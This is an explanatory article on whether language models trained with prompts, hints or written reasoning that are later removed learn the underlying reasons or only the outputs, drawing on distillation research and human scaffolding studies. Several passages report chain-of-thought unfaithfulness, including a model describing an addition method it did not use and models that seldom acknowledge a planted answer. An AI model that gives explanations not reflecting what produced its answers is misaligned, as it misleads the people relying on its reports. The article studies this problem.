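# When a model is trained with support that is later removed, does it learn the reasons or only the outputs?

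## What is the difference between learning a reason and learning an output?

Developers often train language models with help that is later removed, such as instructions, a hint, or a worked solution. The model may still give the right answers without that help, but you can't tell from that alone what it learned. It may have learned the reasons the answers are right, found a different sound way to reach them, or picked up a habit that gives the right answers only on familiar questions.

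### Language models and the help they train with

*Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) defines a large language model as a system that takes text and assigns probabilities to the word that might come next. To write a reply, the program draws one word from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. (The units are actually tokens, which are often fragments of words.) The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the start. What the model does with a prompt depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights using examples. After the long initial training, developers usually add fine-tuning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as using additional data to adapt a model to a specific task or make it more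 useful in general.

No one writes down how the model should solve a problem during training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that models learn their own strategies, and that developers cannot simply read those strategies off. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a reason or only an output.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Each step becomes part of the text the model reads next, so it can read the 13 when it adds up the sides. Without the written steps, the model has to get from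 5 and 12 to 30 inside the network, before it writes the first word of its answer.

To train a model to do without such help, researchers usually have a student model learn to reproduce a teacher model's answers. The two can start as the same model, with the teacher given extra text that the student does not get, although Bengio and colleagues describe the teacher as the more powerful system. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), for instance, researchers used system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) for medical and safety questions, and trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 to behave as the prompts instructed after they were removed.

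Guiding prompts, hints and written steps of this kind are scaffolds, meaning help that a model has during training but not during use. AI engineers also use the word for software built around a model, such as a calculator app that it can call, and Bengio and colleagues define it this way. That software stays in place while the model is in use.

### Three things that "reason" can mean

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests, and its prompt includes the instruction "Approve refunds for faulty goods, because the buyer is entitled to one." The clause after "because" is a written reason, meaning text that justifies an answer. Applying the instruction also takes an intermediate step, which is establishing whether the goods are faulty. Entitlement is a principle, a general consideration that settles new cases, including ones the instruction doesn't mention. For example, a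 buyer who ordered a kettle and received a working toaster is entitled to a refund on the same grounds, even though the toaster isn't faulty.

In a careful human clerk these tend to go together. In language models researchers have found them apart.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the sum at about 92. Another determines that the last digit is 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is correct, but the tracing showed that the model hadn't used it. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training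 text, and learned to add by a separate route.

Researchers call a written reason faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues set a fairly high standard, requiring the text to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they interact. Many chains of thought fall short. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and others in which the prompt contained a planted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that tests of this sort can overstate the problem. In a milder failure, a model may write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then use 13 in the final sum and get the perimeter right, even though the written steps don't lead to that answer.

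A model can also take an intermediate step without writing out a reason. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same Claude model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin" with no text in between. Inside the network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". To test whether the Texas step affected the answer, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one. They report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and this example is one of the successes.

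A model can learn something close to a principle without stating it correctly, as Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) found in *Beyond Prediction*. They invented 48 rules over attributes that could be low, medium or high. One type of rule, for example, requires at least a certain number of conditions to hold. They showed four language models 100 or 200 labeled examples of each rule, enough that only one rule fit them. The models often labeled new cases accurately, but when asked to state the rule, they often got it wrong, typically by adding irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels. Further training on both stating and applying rules made the statements much better and left the labeling as good as before. The test used only 32 new cases per rule and condition, so the models may have been applying an approximation instead of the exact rule, though even then it worked better than the rules they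 stated.

A model may also be able to state a principle but unable to act on it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models in simulated markets where sellers compete by choosing locations. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but acted correctly on such knowledge in only 1 of 135 judgments. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and under one condition its actions were right as often as its descriptions (25.9% for both), so the gap between describing and acting is not a fixed feature of language models.

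### One hundred refunds

Suppose the shop now drops its prompt, perhaps to save the cost of processing it with every request. It trains a student model, without the prompt, on 100 past cases and the decisions that the prompted model made. The item was faulty in 50 of these cases and sound in the other 50. The customers with faulty items all attached a photo, and none of the others did.

On these 100 cases "faulty" and "photo attached" never disagree. A student that approves whenever the item is faulty gets all 100 right. So does a student that approves whenever there is a photo. The difference appears only when the shop tries 20 new cases, 10 of them faulty items without a photo and 10 of them sound items with one. The fault rule scores 20 and the photo rule scores 0. Nor are these the only candidates:

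| Rule the student may have learned | Correct on the 100 training cases | Correct on the 20 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if the item is faulty | 100 | 20 |
| Approve if there is a photo | 100 | 0 |
| Approve only if faulty and with a photo | 100 | 10 |
| Approve if faulty or with a photo | 100 | 10 |

Training corrects the student where its decisions differ from the teacher's. A student that follows the photo rule makes the same decisions as the teacher on these cases, so nothing in the data pushes it toward the fault rule. The teacher was given the instruction and applied it properly, but the student receives only "approve" or "refuse", and either rule would have produced the same words. Which rule it learns therefore depends on what it learned earlier or which pattern it picks up more easily. Checking for a photo is easier than establishing fault, which takes some reading.

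The photo rule is a shortcut in the sense of *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which means it gives right outputs on test cases that resemble the training data but fails off-distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from that data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same text. They concluded that a network's design does not make shortcuts inevitable, and that shortcuts can result from ambiguity in what the training specifies. The refund data are ambiguous in this way. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for measuring such ambiguity. The method trains many models that do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data, and counts how many such models it can produce. A higher count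 means the data are further from determining a single solution.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) connects the problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. "Quus" is an operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past sums fit "quus" as well as "plus", so nothing in them favors 125 over 5. Barman and colleagues see a version of this in models that add almost perfectly at the lengths they trained on but whose accuracy collapses on longer numbers.

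The puzzle applies to people as much as to models, and no amount of testing can solve it, because any finite set of tests is still a finite record. But the shop only needs to exclude the rival rules that a model might plausibly learn, and 20 well-chosen cases are enough to exclude the photo rule. Another 1,000 cases in which photos still accompany faults would not help, because both rules would fit all 1,100.

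Even the full 20 would not show that the model had learned the principle, because the fault rule is not the same as entitlement. If the shop sells a dented display kettle at half price to a buyer who knows about the dent, the buyer can get a refund under the fault rule but, on most views of entitlement, is not entitled to one.

### What can take the place of the steps

In the refund example, the model seems to learn either the right rule or a wrong one. When the scaffold consists of written steps, the model may also learn a different method that gives the right answer. Asked which month comes six months after August, a person might count September, October, November, December, January, February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a study of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, found that the model answers such questions through a general-purpose addition module. *Arithmetic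 in the Wild* (2026) describes the operation as base-10 addition. In ordinary arithmetic, August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and month 14 is February.

A model could learn these questions with the months written out one by one and later have to answer without writing them. It might keep the steps and run through September, October and the rest inside the network. It might replace them with an equivalent procedure, such as addition, which gives the right answer on every input without going through the months in between. Or it might replace them with a shortcut. If all the training questions asked about six months ahead, a list of opposite months (August and February, March and September) would answer them all but fail on a question about five months ahead.

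An equivalent procedure is just as good when only the answer matters. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it, in an algorithm the paper names "Clock". Schools don't teach this method, but it works for a user who only wants the sum. The difference matters when someone wants to check the steps or use them for something else. For example, a model that finds the month six months after August by counting through the months has the information to name the ones in between, while a model that adds 8 and 6 may not.

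Whether a procedure is equivalent or a shortcut depends on which inputs count as fair questions. A memorized table of all 144 combinations of a month with a distance of 0 to 11 months is right on every one of those questions, but it is a shortcut if questions about 30 months also count. The literature does not agree on what "shortcut" means. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a solution that exactly replicates the step-by-step result in a network with far fewer layers than the task has steps. Such a solution would be an equivalent procedure in the sense used here, although the paper also examines how brittle these solutions are in trained networks.

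### A formal definition of internalization

Researchers say that a model has internalized a scaffold when what the scaffold supplied has moved into the weights. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give this an exact form. Let $h_\theta$ be the function that a model with weights $\theta$ computes in a single pass. Let $P(h_\theta)$ be the function that comes from running some longer procedure on top of that model, for example letting it write $T$ words and keeping only the last one as the answer. A model with new weights $\theta'$ internalizes the procedure if

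$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and if it takes less time than the procedure on every input. For a chain of thought the saving is easy to see. If one pass over $n$ words costs $r(n)$, the new model pays $r(n)$, while the old one pays at least $r(n) + r(n+1) + \dots + r(n+T-1)$, because the text grows by a word with each pass. The shop's prompt fits too, as long as longer texts cost more: the slow procedure puts the instruction in front of each request, and the fast one does without.

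Both conditions concern the model's answers and speed, not how it computes the answers. In their introduction, Tsilivis and colleagues write more loosely that the network comes to implement "the same procedure" in far fewer steps, but the definition does not require that. A network can satisfy it by carrying out the old steps layer by layer or by using a quite different parallel method.

A shortcut does not satisfy this definition, because the words "every input" rule out failures on unfamiliar questions. The definition is so demanding that even the networks in Tsilivis and colleagues' own semiautomaton experiments do not meet it, since they often go wrong off-distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore add a relaxed version that covers most of the cases they study. It keeps the condition on speed but requires only that the new model's average error be within a small margin $\varepsilon$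 of the slow procedure's, on inputs from one particular distribution.

This looser criterion admits many systems that the stricter one excluded. The photo rule now counts as having internalized the prompt, because neither it nor the prompted model makes errors on requests like the 100 in the shop's files. The two systems can also meet the criterion while giving different answers. If the slow one errs on 10% of inputs and the fast one on a different 10%, their average errors are identical, but their answers differ on a fifth of inputs.

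The strict version excludes the photo rule, but it cannot show whether the model kept the steps or learned an equivalent procedure. No comparison of final answers can, because both give the same answer on every input. To distinguish them, researchers have to look inside the network. They can use probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activity, or activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

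## How is a scaffold trained away, and what does the training require of the model?

Most methods of removing a scaffold train the student to match a target, usually text that the teacher wrote with the scaffold in place or the probabilities it gave to each token. If the target includes the teacher's written reasoning, the student has to reproduce it, but if the developer keeps only the verdict, the student can reach that verdict in any way.

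### Matching a prompted model's probabilities

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The method trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would respond with one. They wanted an ordinary language model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so they gave it a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the model's behavior, but it took up part of the limited text that the model can read at once and required extra computation and memory in every conversation.

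The researchers wanted a model that behaved as if it had just read the prompt. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would instead have taught the model to predict text like the prompt. They illustrate the difference with counting. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next, whereas fine-tuning on that list teaches it to predict similar lists, not to predict 64 when no text comes before.

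To get one, they put the prompt in front of ordinary text, half of it from the usual training data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They ran their largest model, with 52 billion weights, on this text and stored the 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Then they removed the prompt and trained models of every size to give the same probabilities on the same text, grouping all other tokens into a 51st option. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to 350 million tokens, then used the resulting models as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior.

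The training reduces a measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $v$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. With a scaffold $c$, the loss (the number that training tries to bring down) is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forward}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

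Here $x$ is the input, such as a refund request, $y$ is the text that follows it, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of $y$ before position $t$. The teacher's next-token probabilities, $p_T$, depend on the scaffold, the input and the text so far. The student has weights $\theta$, and its next-token probabilities, $p_\theta$, depend only on the input and the text so far. The sum runs over positions in $y$, and $\mathbb E$ is an average over the training examples.

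Suppose the shop's prompted model is about to write its decision and gives "approve" 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence at that position is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.3649-0.1386\approx 0.226 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training brings this down by raising the student's 0.6.

Probabilities carry more information than a verdict alone. If the teacher gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 for a shattered kettle and 0.6 for a slightly wobbly one, a student that only checks for a photo can't match both numbers. Matching probabilities therefore excludes some shortcuts that matching verdicts would allow, but not a shortcut that also tracks the teacher's confidence, as the sharpness of the photo might.

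Askell and colleagues trained the student to match the prompted model's predictions for every token after the prompt, including any reasoning in the Stack Exchange answers. But strangers on the internet wrote that reasoning, and the prompt gave examples of good conduct with little explanation of why it was good. The student came close to matching the prompted model. In side-by-side comparisons, contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues regard as weak evidence that distillation lost something.

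### Cutting the reasoning out of the target

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, generalized the method by letting the developer edit both sides of the comparison. The developer chooses what the teacher reads and what the student reads, and also supplies an "answer extractor" $f$. This function takes the teacher's full response and returns the part that the student has to reproduce. In the simplest case, where the student reads only the bare input, training minimizes

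$$-\,\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid c,x)}\big[\ln p_\theta(f(y)\mid x)\big],$$

which is small when the student gives a high probability to whatever $f$ has left.

Suppose the shop's prompted model writes, "The kettle leaks, so it is faulty. Approve." If $f$ leaves this alone, the student has to produce both sentences. If $f$ keeps only the last word, the sentence about the leak affects the student's weights only through the verdict it led to. With the reasoning gone, the student has to match an average over everything the teacher might have written on the way:

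$$p_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_z p_T(z\mid c,x)\,p_T(a\mid z,c,x),$$

where $z$ is a piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer. If the teacher reasons its way to "approve" in seven tries out of ten, the student should give "approve" a probability of 0.7. Nothing on the student's side of the equation corresponds to $z$.

Snell and colleagues used the version of $f$ that removes the working to train a small model to add without written steps. In their other main experiments, $f$ left the teacher's output unchanged, but the teacher gave its answers without working, so the student still learned from answers alone.

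Reasons in the teacher's prompt can still influence a student that never sees them. In one experiment, the teacher's prompt explained why sample answers were right or wrong, and the student's prompt was the same but without the explanations. Across ten tasks, the more the explanations helped the teacher, the more distillation helped the student (correlation 0.75). The explanations changed the teacher's answers, and the student learned from those answers. It may also have learned the reasons behind them, but better answers on the same tasks don't establish that.

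### Deleting the prompt and keeping the text

Storing the teacher's probabilities requires access to them, and the files get large. A cruder procedure is to sample responses with the prompt in place, delete the prompt, and fine-tune the student on the remaining text. On average this is the same training, because the expected penalty on text sampled from the teacher equals the forward KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty that the student can't change. In the refund example, the expected penalty is 0.226 + 0.325 = 0.551 nats. Individual samples are noisier because each position supplies one token instead of a set of probabilities.

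*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools. The agents could load a "skill", a written procedure for work such as debugging, but in only 3.2% of about 3.35 million recorded sessions did an agent successfully load a skill and then take any action. The researchers selected good sessions in which the agent had applied a widely useful skill. They then removed the request for the skill, its text and the agent's remarks about using it, leaving about 10,000 edited sessions. The student trained on the agent's later writing and actions, so it imitated any reasoning that the agent had put in its own words, without the instructions behind that reasoning.

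Training Qwen3-8B only on sessions with the skill removed had the side effect of making it call less often for skills covering things a model can't be expected to memorize, such as a company's private interface. It called for these skills in 13% of test cases where the original agent had used one, down from 50% before training. The edited sessions fit "do this work without a skill" and "don't use skills" about equally well. When Liu and colleagues mixed in one session with the skills left intact for every four edited ones, the rate recovered to 53%. Ratings of the model's work without skills still rose by 43% over the untrained model, though the rater, Claude Opus 4.8, had also chosen and edited the training sessions.

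### Training on the student's own writing

In all these procedures the student learns from text that it did not write. In use it has to continue its own text, and an early slip can lead it somewhere that no training example covered. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* deals with this by having the student write the response, without the scaffold. The teacher then reads the response with the scaffold in front of it, and at each token its probabilities show what it would have written next. The loss is

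$$\mathcal L_{\text{reverse}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The response $y$ now comes from the student, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and the student and teacher have swapped places inside the divergence. The same refund probabilities give a different number:

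$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx -0.2433+0.5545\approx 0.311 \text{ nats}.$$

The direction of the divergence matters most when the student can't match the teacher completely. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to justify a refund by the fault or by the buyer's entitlement, and the student mentions the fault 99% of the time. The forward divergence is 1.61 nats and the reverse is 0.64. The forward loss heavily penalizes a student for neglecting something the teacher would write, while the reverse loss mainly penalizes it for writing what the teacher wouldn't. A small student trained with the reverse loss may therefore learn one of the teacher's justifications and lose the other.

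The loss covers the whole response. For math problems, the student wrote out its thinking before answering, in responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and the teacher scored both the thinking and the answer. For medical questions, the researchers distilled both the choice and the explanation. So the student learns to write reasoning to which the teacher assigns high probability, but it learns this by having its own responses corrected rather than by copying.

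In the math experiments, the scaffold was a list of lessons that a model had drawn from earlier problems, and the template around it included an instruction to explain which lessons the model was using. A student that matched this teacher closely might learn to cite lessons it has never been shown. Liu and colleagues deleted such remarks from their sessions.

Keeping the teacher's weights fixed also helped. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, students solved 53.9% of the test puzzles with a fixed teacher and 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student. The student also did better than the fixed teacher it was imitating, which solved 48.4% with its notes. The researchers attribute this to the extra puzzles the student saw in training. But the margin was seven puzzles out of 128, and they reported whichever saved version of the student scored best on the test, so the true margin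 could easily be smaller.

### Withdrawing the scaffold in stages

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed written steps a few tokens at a time. Their example is 12 × 34, which breaks into 48 + 360 = 408. They wrote the digits in reverse order, which makes them easier for the model to predict, so the working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer "8 0 4". At first the model trains on all of this. Then the 8 goes from the start of the working, then the 4, then the plus sign, until the answer comes straight after the question. The loss at training step $t$ is

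$$-\ln p_\theta\big(y,\;z_{1+\min(s(t),m)\,:\,m}\mid x\big),\qquad s(t)=\Big\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T}\Big\rfloor .$$

In this formula, $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the answer, and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the tokens of the working, of which the first $s(t)$ have been removed by step $t$. $T$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data, and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens removed per pass. Training on seven-digit multiplication removed 8 tokens per pass, so a typical working of 148 tokens took 18.5 passes to remove.

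Each removal changes the task abruptly, and early runs were unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer, which uses a record of earlier adjustments to size each new one, each time they removed another token. They also removed extra tokens ahead of schedule about 2% of the time to give the model some practice at the next stage before reaching it.

Here the reasoning starts as part of the target and is eventually removed. By the last stage the loss is $-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the same loss a developer would use to train a model on answers alone. Yet Deng and colleagues got high accuracy on multiplication problems that a model trained only on answers failed on. Since the final loss is the same, the advantage must come from the weights learned in the earlier stages.

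*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) uses a variant that replaces the intermediate steps with placeholder tokens, starting with the earliest, between 10% and 60% of the way through training. The placeholders keep the positions the words occupied, which the model can use for extra computation.

Prompts can also be removed in stages. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of written skills during reinforcement learning and reduced the number allowed at each stage until none remained. During training, they tested the agent with and without each skill file and dropped the files that no longer helped. The agent had no teacher's text to imitate. It was rewarded for finishing the task, with a bonus for representing its history compactly, so training could strengthen any reasoning that came before a success, whether or not it had contributed. *SKILLC*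 (2026) points out that if all attempts at a task use the same prompt, the reward can't distinguish successes that needed the skill from those that didn't. Its method runs the task with and without the skill and shifts credit toward success without it.

### Cost, privacy and methods that need only one pass

Developers mostly train a scaffold away to save money and time. Long system prompts, for example, delay every reply. In Snell and colleagues' experiment with distilled task instructions, the student used 11 times fewer tokens than the teacher and kept much of the benefit. Its score on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with the teacher's 43.4.

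But distillation has a cost of its own, because each new prompt needs a training run. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, avoid this with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is weights for another network. It reads a document once and produces a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the main model's weights. Each change has the form

$$W' = W+\alpha BA,$$

where $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, $A$ and $B$ are much thinner tables that the hypernetwork fills in, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The researchers trained the hypernetwork with the forward loss on a large collection of documents, so that the model with the adapter would answer questions as the same model does with the document in front of it.

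A new document then takes less than a second to process. Ordinary distillation took about 40 seconds when it trained on the same question used to test it, which risks fitting that question and little else. Generating a range of practice questions first raised the time to more than 100 seconds. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it gets when it can read the passage. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, generate the whole adapter jointly instead of treating each layer separately. Their model beats earlier hypernetworks but still does worse than a model that reads the document.

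Charakorn and colleagues suggest that users could load long private documents this way, mainly to save memory. The ordinary model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question about a 128,000-token document, while the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes. A developer who used the method to hide a confidential prompt from users could not rely on it staying secret, because in the same experiments the adapted model could repeat a four-digit number from a document that was no longer in its context.

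### What a perfect match guarantees

If training brought the loss to zero, the student would give the same probabilities as the teacher with its scaffold at every position in the training data. A KL divergence is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero at every position. On those inputs, the student would write the same reasoning as often as the teacher does, or the same answers if the developer cut the reasoning from the target. This is true of both the forward and the reverse loss, which differ only in how they penalize a student that doesn't match the teacher.

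Training may not fully close the gap between student and teacher. A fixed prompt is the same for every input, so the student can learn it once. A scaffold that changes with each input is harder to learn, because the student has to infer from the input what the teacher could read. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator that saw only the user's request to match a teacher that saw an agent's improved version of it. The student's average score rose from 60.5 to 65.1, but it could learn only the improvements that were predictable from the request.

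Even when the loss is zero, the guarantee covers only the training inputs. Snell and colleagues showed this when they trained a student to associate numbers with four tasks, so that it would perform the right task given only the number. At first each number came with its own kind of text. If 0 always means "judge the sentiment" and always comes with a film review, the student can ignore the number and go by the review. To check for this, the researchers gave it the wrong numbers, which should have sharply lowered its accuracy if it was using them. It scored 61%, compared with 68% for the right numbers. When they trained it again with every kind of text under every number, it scored 16% with the wrong numbers and 70% with the right ones. The form of the loss was the same both times, and only the mixture of inputs had changed.

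The guarantee is even weaker for a hypernetwork, because it was trained on other documents. A perfect score on those documents wouldn't ensure a match on the one a user loads.

The loss compares only outputs, so it can't show what happens inside the network, even when the student imitates reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, got a sum right and said it had carried the 1, though it hadn't. A student could learn to give the same answer and explanation without carrying anything either.

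In every formula here, the student is trained without $c$. The loss therefore doesn't constrain $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)$, the student's behavior when someone puts the old prompt back, which *When Context Returns* (2026) examines. The shop's student might treat the restored instruction as redundant, or it might apply the instruction on top of what it learned in training and refuse refunds that both the teacher and the student without the prompt would have approved.

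## What happens to human learners when support is withdrawn?

A pupil who solves every exercise with help may fail the same exercises alone. Psychologists have spent decades testing which kinds of help cause this. People learn differently from neural networks, so the findings may not apply to models, but many of the experimental designs do.

### Where the word "scaffolding" comes from

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross brought the word "scaffolding" into research on teaching in 1976. They described how a tutor helped children aged three, four and five to build a wooden pyramid that was too hard for them to build alone. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* describes six jobs for the tutor, taken from a 1990 book by Barbara Rogoff. To motivate the child, the tutor wins the child's interest, keeps the child working toward the goal and limits frustration. The tutor also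 reduces the task to manageable steps, demonstrates a good solution, and points out where the child's attempt falls short of it.

Later accounts usually describe scaffolding in three parts. The tutor fits the help to what the learner can already do, withdraws it gradually as the learner improves (fading), and finally hands over responsibility for the whole task. A developer who trains a model to match a prompted teacher, as Askell and colleagues did, skips the first two parts.

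The 1976 paper is weak evidence that scaffolding works. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* points out that the study was descriptive and observed only one tutor. Such a study can describe what a good tutor does, but it can't show that the children learned more than they would have with another kind of help.

### Fading worked examples

Better evidence comes from experiments on worked examples, which are problems printed with their full solutions. Take a probability problem of the kind these experiments often used. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. To find the chance of drawing red and then white, the solution goes through three steps:

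1. The chance that the first ball is red is 3/5.
2. Four balls are left and two are white, so the chance that the second is white is 2/4.
3. The chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

Teachers often alternate full examples like this one with similar problems to solve. Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues tried a more gradual transition. Learners first read a complete solution, then filled in one missing step of the next one, then two steps, until they were solving whole problems. Backward fading removes the last step first, so the learner starts by multiplying 3/5 by 2/4. Forward fading removes the first step first, so the learner starts by working out the 3/5.

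In one field experiment and two laboratory experiments, Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues (2002) found that learners did better on near transfer (new problems that the same steps would solve) after fading than after example-problem pairs. Backward fading worked better than forward fading. But in a follow-up two years later, the order made no difference, and learners learned most about the principles they had to supply themselves. The advantage of backward fading may therefore have depended more on which steps learners practiced than on the order in which steps were removed.

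Fading was less dependable on far transfer, where the learner has to adapt the method. For example, suppose the person puts the first ball back before drawing again. The chance for the second draw is now 2/5, and the answer is 6/25. A learner who takes one off the bottom of the second fraction out of habit, without knowing the reason for that step, will answer 3/10 again.

Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, tried to fix this with prompts that asked learners to identify the principle behind each worked step. For the third step above, that would be the multiplication rule, which gives the chance that two things both happen. In two experiments, fading with these prompts produced medium to large improvements on both near and far transfer, and the learners needed no extra time. This is some evidence that people can follow correct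 steps without picking up the principle, and that asking for the principle helps. The prompts may have helped because learners used the principle they had named, or only because they read the steps more carefully when they expected a question.

### Help that gets in the way

*Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, by Renkl and Atkinson, describes research in which studying worked examples is very effective at first, but solving problems is better later. Renkl and Atkinson explain this through cognitive load, the demand that a task places on limited working memory. A beginner who has to search for a solution may have little attention left for learning from it. As the steps become familiar, they take less attention, and the learner can do more of the work.

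Help that improves a novice's learning can hold back a more advanced learner, which Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues named the expertise reversal effect. A full solution, for example, gives someone who already knows the method extra text to read and compare with their own approach. Any fixed schedule for withdrawing help will therefore be too fast for some people and too slow for others.

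Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) compared three versions of Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that guides students through problems, in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*. One version gave students only problems. Another added worked examples and faded them on a fixed schedule, and the third faded them according to how well each student understood them. In a laboratory and a classroom experiment, they found evidence that students learned most with adaptive fading and least with problems alone. Lu and colleagues' method for training agents is adaptive in much the same way, since it dropped a skill file once the file stopped improving the agent's results.

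### Practicing well and learning little

How well someone does during practice can be a poor guide to what they've learned. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) define learning as a relatively permanent capability and separate it from temporary effects on performance, which may vanish or change markedly once the learner has rested or the practice conditions no longer apply. Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork reviewed the same distinction at length in 2015.

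To measure learning, researchers give everyone the same test with no support. A retention test repeats the practiced task after a delay, such as a day or a week. A transfer test uses a different task. Since all groups take the test under the same conditions, a difference in their scores should come from how they practiced.

In a well-known 1990 study, Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt had people practice an arm movement. Some got feedback on their accuracy after every attempt. Others got it after only half of their attempts, often at first and less often later. In a later test without feedback, the group that had received less of it did better. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite state the guidance hypothesis, which is that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce their errors and harms when they come to rely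 on it. A person who hears "five centimeters too far" after each attempt can keep correcting by that amount without learning to sense when the movement is right.

Textbooks repeat the idea that people learn motor skills better with less frequent feedback, but the evidence has not held up well. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several studies that don't fit it, including the first experiment in Winstein and Schmidt's own paper. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, combined the available experiments and found that reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, on an immediate test or on a delayed test. They also judged that the experiments had far too few participants to detect an effect of a realistic size, so the effect could still be real.

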